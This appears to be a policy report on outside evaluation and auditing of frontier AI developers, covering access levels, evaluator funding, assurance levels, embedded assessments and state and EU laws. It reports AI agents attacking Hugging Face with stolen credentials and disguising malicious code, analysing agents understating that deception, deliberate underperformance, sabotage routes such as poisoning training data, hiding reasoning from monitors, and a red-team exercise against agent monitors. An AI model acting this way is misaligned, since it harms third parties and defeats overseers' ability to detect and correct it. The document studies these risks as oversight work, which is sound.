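Outside evaluators who can publish freely may still be wrong if the company shows them too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into use of the model, information about it, and time. Too little of any of these can cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) and sometimes to overestimate one (a false positive).

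With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its responses. The main worry is a false negative. For example, a refusal can look like ignorance unless the evaluator can also use a helpful-only version or read the model's reasoning. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it.

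Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Evaluators can use them to calculate the chance of a particular answer without running the model repeatedly until that answer appears. They may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting does not reveal.

White-box access includes everything inside the model. An evaluator could use it to look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, something OpenAI probably couldn't reliably catch in GPT-6 Astra. But Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

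Too little information can lead an evaluator to underestimate or overestimate a model's danger. If the developer doesn't mention that it plans to connect the model to laboratory software, the evaluator will test a weaker system than the one customers get and may wrongly conclude that the product is safe. An evaluator who isn't told that the test questions were in the training data may mistake memorized answers for skill and overestimate the danger.

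Developers sometimes offer a short assurance in place of the data. Charnock and colleagues mention an attestation in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance could help catch an obvious mistake by METR, unless OpenAI had made the same mistake.

The agreed scope can also keep important information from outsiders. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. But according to MINT Research, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Readers therefore could not conclude from METR's work that OpenAI had fixed the cause.

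Evaluators who have too little time mostly miss abilities the model has. In a week or two, they can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or find a better way to prompt the model. They may also overestimate an ability if they don't have time to repeat a test that went wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had at most 15 business days for GPT-6.2 Astra. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the results may describe a version that nobody will use.

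Poor working conditions can waste an evaluator's testing time. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes strict limits on the number of requests, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that switch to a weaker version of a model under heavy load without telling anyone. An evaluator who doesn't notice the switch will underestimate the model. If the developer updates the model during testing, the earlier results may no longer apply.

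Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters switched on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief claims about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
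| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its answers | Settings for tools, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings, training with the evaluator's own objective | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

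AL1 is supposed to be the minimum under the EU code, yet the tests of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra allowed less time than it requires. The levels are the researchers' own interpretation of the code, based on public information, so companies might reasonably dispute them. Generous access of one kind also doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who is given every internal document but only three days won't have time to read them all.

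METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. It still said that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't establish whether future models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

Companies have good reason to be careful, since an outsider who knows how to get around a model's safeguards could leak the method. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

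To reduce the risk, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that at the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The precaution is sensible, but it presumably means fewer colleagues can check the work for mistakes.

### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable ones. But OpenAI can still choose a different firm next time, and an evaluator that gets half its income from one developer has reason to worry about losing that work even if its current fee is guaranteed.

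The evaluators have different funding policies. METR says it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. AVERI similarly refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research.

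Apollo Research generally asks for payment at market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Apollo Research turns down work if the fee depends on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation. The rule on investments became more relevant in January 2026, when Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders.

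The case against having a company pay its own evaluators comes mostly from financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research that found auditors' incentives bias their conclusions in favour of management. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there, and banning company payments to evaluators wouldn't address either problem.

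Testing models without payment has drawbacks too. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR competes with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand how those companies train and safeguard their models. She says fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, especially as the companies' pay rises. METR can manage this better than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small group of virologists probably couldn't raise enough to test models for free. If every evaluator had to refuse payment, there would be fewer of them, and donors would decide which risks they examined.

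METR's case also shows that an evaluator gains little independence just by refusing payment. METR left unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report although none of the companies was paying it. It depended on them for access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a contract. METR lists only three assessments with no company involvement, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, which it could study without the developers' help because the weights are public.

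It is reasonable for OpenAI to pay a biologist who writes test questions, because this is several weeks of skilled work and the biologist doesn't judge whether the model is safe. The conflict of interest is much more serious for an evaluator who tells the public that a model is below a threshold. Readers should at least know whether the company paid for that evaluation, and roughly how much of the evaluator's income comes from the company.

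### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, so no company could reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. This differs from a company's own grant programme, such as Anthropic's 2024 offer to fund outside groups to develop evaluations. The Stack reported that it was unclear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry.

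Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million, enough to support several organisations the size of METR. However, the estimate seems to use the companies' total capital spending. Companies could considerably reduce their contributions if they could decide how much of a data centre counted as AI development.

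An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, including experience and security, and approve their methods. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

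Rotating evaluators would be difficult at first because few organisations can do this work. Perhaps only two or three teams could run a serious virology test, and some of them already write questions for the developers. The fund would also need protection from its contributors. If companies could leave whenever they liked, the largest might influence the choice of evaluators by threatening to stop paying, as effectively as it could through a direct contract.

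According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has similarly raised the possibility of pooled industry money and of a rule under which companies pay for an audit but don't choose the auditor. He was more confident that the industry needs some explicit policy, because without one it could drift towards company money and weak standards.

Neither arrangement would by itself give evaluators better access or the right to publish. An evaluator paid by the fund could still get only one week with a model and need the developer's written approval to publish its report. The fund could refuse to send evaluators until a company agreed to better terms, but the company could decline the test as long as outside testing is voluntary.

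## How does advice differ from an independent audit?

An evaluator with secure funding and the right to publish may still not be carrying out an audit. Industries with a long history of inspections classify them by who does them. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks itself. A second party has its own interest in the organisation, as when a car maker inspects a supplier. A third party is independent of both. Some writers on AI also count the developer's contractors as second parties, which would include most people who write test questions.

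*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines "third party" more loosely. A firm that the developer pays can still qualify if it has no direct financial stake in the developer and doesn't get too much of its revenue from the developer. A developer's internal audit department doesn't qualify, even if it is fairly separate from the product teams.

The paper defines an audit of an AI developer as verifying the company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking a specific fact, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The standards can come from laws, industry practice or the company's own policies.

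An audit against a company's own policy is only as demanding as the policy, and safety frameworks are often vague. According to the paper, there are not yet agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing AI developers, so a lot depends on what the auditor decides to look for.

### Six differences

The table compares advice with an independent evaluation and with an audit as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes it.

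| | Advice | Independent evaluation | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the question? | The developer | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The auditor, who can adjust the scope along the way |
| Who chooses the method? | The developer | The evaluator | The auditor |
| What standard applies? | Whatever the developer uses | The evaluator's own view of what is dangerous | Law, industry practice or company policy |
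| What non-public evidence does the outsider see? | What the task requires | Usually an unreleased model and some background | Enough documents, systems and staff to check the company's claims |
| Who controls publication? | The developer | It depends on the contract | The auditor, apart from redactions of sensitive information |
| What follows from a bad result? | The developer decides | Readers may hear about it | The auditor gives an unfavourable conclusion or withdraws an earlier favourable one |

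An audit requires more than the choice of method, which gets the most attention. An auditor of the models that SecureBio tested would also have had to check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework.

Control over the question matters because an outsider can assess one model correctly but still misjudge the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error. For example, a company's best-known product may be well protected while its staff use a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. An auditor limited to the question in the contract may notice such a problem but be unable to investigate it.

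Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need can say so in their formal opinion. The paper recommends that AI auditors similarly draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. But an auditor can't stop a release. Unless a law sets the consequences, they depend on how the company's board, customers and insurers react.

### Four levels of assurance

Two honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports:

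| Level | Typical access | Duration | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Months | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
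| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts what the company says. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what staff say about how they trained a model. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, the auditor monitors the company for years. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat, and the paper suggests that this level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

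The costs are rough estimates, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper came out. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them.

The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of practice at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and few assessments covered how a company made decisions. It says that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields, and that AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist. It cites a review by METR as one of the first AAL-1 audits. That classification seems reasonable, but three of the paper's authors work at METR.

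### From question writers to the GPT-5 evaluation

Writing test questions falls below the lowest level on this scale. The specialist who writes them may never see the model's answers and doesn't judge any of the company's claims. Experts who probe a model and score it come a little closer to that level, but the developer still sets the question and interprets the scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the gpt-oss review among promising early examples but doesn't assign it a level. The review probably falls just short of AAL-1, because METR gave no overall verdict.

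For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used its own tests, so it had much more control than an adviser. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR needed to make but couldn't check by testing the model. METR later used a similar list with Anthropic and printed it in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The developer had to say whether it could confirm, among other things, that:

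- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
- the model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about;
- it had no reason to think that the model's written reasoning looked misleadingly innocent.

If one of these assumptions is false, a model can look much safer in METR's tests than it is. The checklist is useful even though METR has to rely on the company's answers, because the company now has to address these points.

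METR's GPT-5 work was an independent evaluation with some features of an AAL-1 audit. METR tested the model and obtained written statements about its training, as an AAL-1 auditor would. But METR assessed what GPT-5 could do, rather than whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, and OpenAI had the right to approve the report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its pilot risk report from summer 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Its general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable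 dangerous goals.

METR spent about ten weeks on its review. It received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. It could also speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

After reading Anthropic's answers to the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, which is a good way to catch misleading ones. Anthropic agreed to the interviews, but METR completed only one before publication. METR found no substantial inconsistencies. One employee can't know everything about how a company trains its models, so this was a weak check.

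METR's follow-up questions achieved more, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a checklist without follow-up would have left the original answer uncorrected.

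METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it had three significant criticisms:

- Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing, especially after the training pressure that Anthropic had found.
- The model might recognise that it was being tested without showing this in its reasoning. Anthropic relied heavily on its alignment tests and, in METR's view, was too confident that they weren't affected.
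- For some routes to sabotage, Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of the actions a model would need to take.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. That reasoning weakens as models become more capable.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the problems and METR found some new ones. METR disclosed the earlier numbers in a footnote. Without them, a reader of the final report would underestimate how much METR had found.

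The review fits AAL-1 well. METR saw confidential documents and reached a verdict, but it relied mostly on what Anthropic told it. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time wouldn't have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but made no changes.

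The two reviews that followed in March and May 2026 are also at about this level. In the May review, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, such as internal tests and the staff survey. In 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to judge whether its redactions were fair, and METR thought they were. The 2026 report had no specific redactions to judge, because Anthropic had summarised the evidence instead of printing it with parts blacked out. METR didn't review whether it was right to leave the evidence out. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report altogether.

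METR also tried a more direct check on Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks inside the company attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says the assignment was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. According to METR (2026), the staff member found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

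This exercise tested how the monitoring worked in practice, which document reviews can't do, and it made METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 more credible. But the full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version, so the public has to rely on METR's account of how serious the vulnerabilities were.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face breach

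METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had a different purpose, which was to find out what the agents had done. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, at first for only two days, and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other sources also describe severe limits on the investigation.)

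The investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activity started earlier and continued later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the investigators also couldn't question the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant nobody could rerun the situation with one detail changed to find out what caused the behaviour.

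The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The agent analysing this didn't plainly describe it as deceptive, and a second analysing agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying it was. METR found no evidence that either had misled it on purpose. But the investigators could correct this account only because they rechecked it, and they can't have rechecked everything.

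The investigators reconstructed one week of events and didn't assess OpenAI's practices against a standard, so it would be misleading to call their work an audit. In one respect they had deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor, since they could study the agents' reasoning during a real incident. But they spent only six days on site, while AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks, and OpenAI could redact the report.

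### What embedded assessment has become

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat production.

Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can't properly judge some risks by prompting a model remotely. They recommend starting with how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The developer should make a senior employee accountable for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved problems should go to the board.

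Evaluators who work on site will see trade secrets by accident, and the company may worry about what happens if they come across something illegal. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Evaluators may also come to identify with the people they work beside. Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

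The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements. The table's details on Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The details on OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Mother Jones article.

| | Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
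| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Enough people to cover the necessary expertise | Six | Six |
| Duration | Continuous | Not stated | Four months |
| Access | Same as employees doing similar work | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Scoped; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Same as employees doing similar work | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff |
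| Publication | Detailed report at least every quarter | METR publishes; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information | Public reports; Apollo Research can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's arrangement is the stronger of the two. METR's access probably now meets much of what AAL-2 requires. If so, the paper's judgement about the best current practice is out of date for Anthropic. The arrangement still isn't a full AAL-2 audit, because METR has no agreed standard to audit against and nobody accredits auditors in this field.

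Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in arguing for more outside testing, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute.

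METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of what happens after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its estimate of the speed-up, which an ordinary company would have been tempted to keep quiet. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. These findings don't obviously fit UA.News's examples of what Anthropic may remove, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Either the full list is longer or the report came under different terms.

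Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The outsiders had better access than almost anyone before them, but Anthropic still made its own decision about Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's four agreements are narrower. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's work at OpenAI will be less extensive than the alignment assessment it proposed in October, and the terms for Goodfire are vague. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report).

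OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a pilot, and a narrow assessment is better than none. But Altman had promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements don't meet that promise. This makes Apollo Research's right to explain its limits especially valuable, because readers can then find out what it couldn't examine.

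Developers depend most on outside knowledge in biology, but the outside experts there still have some of the weakest rights. Neither company has announced that embedded evaluators will check its tests for biological weapons capabilities. At Anthropic, SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers of outside assessors. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

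### Should developers check their own work?

The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work. In its view, a review of methods is more suitable than new tests in some cases, and the gpt-oss experiment was probably one of them. The developer also knows the model best and can test it at every stage of training.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers shouldn't be left to check their own work. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to decide its precautions are good enough, and may pressure its safety staff to agree. People who work closely together also tend to stop questioning one another's assumptions. The paper's main warning comes from aviation, where regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work on the 737 MAX before two fatal crashes.

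The two sides are closer than this suggests. The paper accepts that audits complement internal safety work rather than replace it. They disagree mostly about what is likely to go wrong. If the main danger is an honest mistake, early advice is probably the best use of an outsider's time. Anthropic's wrong answer about training pressure was apparently such a mistake, and the company was quite willing to correct it. Advice is much less useful if the main danger is that a company badly wants to release a model, because the company can decline the advice. The public then needs someone who can examine the evidence without the company's permission and say that the company is wrong.

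Both dangers are real, and an adviser is poorly placed to deal with the second. However, nobody has shown that audits work well for AI. The evidence comes largely from industries where auditors check things that people already know how to measure fairly reliably, such as a company's cash. Nobody can yet measure precisely how much a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon. A premature audit could give the public more confidence than the science supports. The paper recognises this problem from finance, where people often assume that an audit rules out fraud.

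### Can an adviser later audit the same tests?

Finance has dealt with the conflict between advising and auditing for much longer. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of listed US companies from also doing certain other jobs for them, such as keeping their books or designing their financial information systems. One problem was the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Another was that an auditor who finds a fault in a system it designed has to report its own mistake, which would be awkward even if it had designed the system for free.

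*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same strict separation for AI. This would rule out some obvious candidates for auditor, such as SecureBio for OpenAI's virology test. SecureBio supplied the questions for that test, so it would have to judge its own questions. It could reasonably audit a test that another group had written.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator raises the same difficulty. It named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty is apparently the same firm that helped Anthropic develop its computational biology tasks for Opus 4. It could assess how Anthropic monitors its agents without judging those tasks, but someone else should examine the biology tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also reports a commercial conflict. Anthropic pays for the assessment and has run a joint business group with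 Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The separation shouldn't be so strict that an auditor can't point out errors. METR asked Anthropic for corrections in 2025 and then judged the corrected report, much as a financial auditor asks a client to fix its accounts before signing them. The problem starts when the auditor also supplies the fix. For example, METR's embedded exercise in March produced records of covert attacks and a small set of attack ideas, which METR expects to be useful for improving Anthropic's monitoring. If Anthropic trains its monitors on this material and METR later tests them with similar attacks, a good score may only mean that the monitors have learned to catch METR's kind of attack. METR would need new attacks, preferably from people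 who hadn't worked on the old ones.

Computer security seems to be a counterexample. The same firm of penetration testers can break into a client's systems, help fix the weaknesses, and then try again. This works because it is fairly clear whether the second attack succeeds. Deciding whether a set of virology questions measures a dangerous ability takes much more judgement, so it matters more that the person deciding didn't write the questions.

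A complete ban would be hard to apply now, because so few people understand both dangerous biology and AI testing. The paper allows exceptions if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. It suggests that people who recently worked for an AI company could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The same arrangement could work for advisers. A virologist who wrote questions for OpenAI could explain to the auditor where they came from and what they were meant to measure, and the auditor would decide whether the questions were good enough.

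## What do laws and official codes require?

Until recently, developers decided whether to let outsiders test or audit their models, but laws and official codes now impose some duties. A rule can require a developer to describe how it uses outsiders, to involve them in its tests, or to pay for an independent audit. The first requirement is the easiest to meet, since a developer could presumably comply by reporting that it used no outsiders.

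California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside experts. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to actually involve outside experts, but companies don't have to sign it. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028.

| Rule | Who it applies to | How it treats independence | What the public gets | Maximum penalty for a false or missing statement |
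| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Signatories whose models may pose "systemic risk" | Evaluators must be independent, external and qualified | At most summaries; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No test for evaluators | Safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
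| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No test for evaluators | Safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No test for evaluators; auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other | Safety framework; a report with each new model; a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

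A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### Describing the use of outsiders

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.

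The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. New York's attorney general might argue that this implies some use of third parties, since it is hard for a developer to describe in detail how it handles something it never does. But no provision plainly requires developers to use third parties.

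The framework covers the company's general approach. Information about a particular model belongs in a transparency report, which the developer must publish no later than the release. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, among other things, their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois use the same wording about evaluators. In all three states, a system card that contains this information is enough.

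Neither New York nor Illinois defines "third-party evaluator" or lists what a statement of "extent" must contain. The statement might need to give names, dates and the model version, or a single sentence might be enough. A lenient regulator might accept a line like Anthropic's about Opus 5.5, which mentions only unnamed "external testing", but a strict one probably would not.

It's also unclear what a developer must write if it used no evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) paraphrases the duty as disclosing the involvement of evaluators "if any", which suggests that such a developer could say nothing. The statutory wording slightly favors requiring a statement, because it covers the extent of evaluators' involvement, and "none" is a valid answer. Until someone settles this, a system card that doesn't mention evaluators could mean that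 there were none or that the developer left out a required statement.

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that invented an outside evaluation would clearly break this rule, but one that called its question writers "independent evaluators" could argue that the law doesn't define evaluators. Only a state's attorney general can enforce these laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a specialist can't sue under them if a developer misdescribes the specialist's work.

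The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent.

A developer can also face a fine for breaking its own framework, so a firm promise of outside testing becomes enforceable once the developer includes it in that framework.

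New York's requirements could become more precise. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, so it could probably make developers name their evaluators and state what each one did.

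### Involving outsiders under the EU code

The EU's AI Act is binding and sets additional rules for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a way to comply with the Act. They may also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

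Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs the code's safety chapter must ensure that independent external evaluators test its model, unless one of two exceptions applies. None of the three American states imposes this duty.

One exception to outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, this depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. The exception is reasonable for a minor update, since repeating every outside test would take evaluators' time for little benefit. But if the scores come from the developer's own tests, a badly designed test could make outside evaluation seem unnecessary when it is most needed.

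The other exception applies if the company can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. This could easily happen in biology, where evaluators are scarce. A developer could also fail to find one because it only asked a week before release, when every qualified group was busy. The code therefore expects companies to start looking early.

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Their report on each model should include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why an exception applied. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the EU has developers disclose directly to regulators, whereas California makes them publish. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about an outside test.

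The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. A company that skips the outside evaluation hasn't automatically broken the AI Act, even if it signed the code, because it can try to persuade the Commission that it met the Act's requirements in another way. That is probably harder than following the code.

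### Being audited in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Advocates had wanted audits in those states too, but MultiState reports that the provision was dropped from both laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a framework and hire an auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

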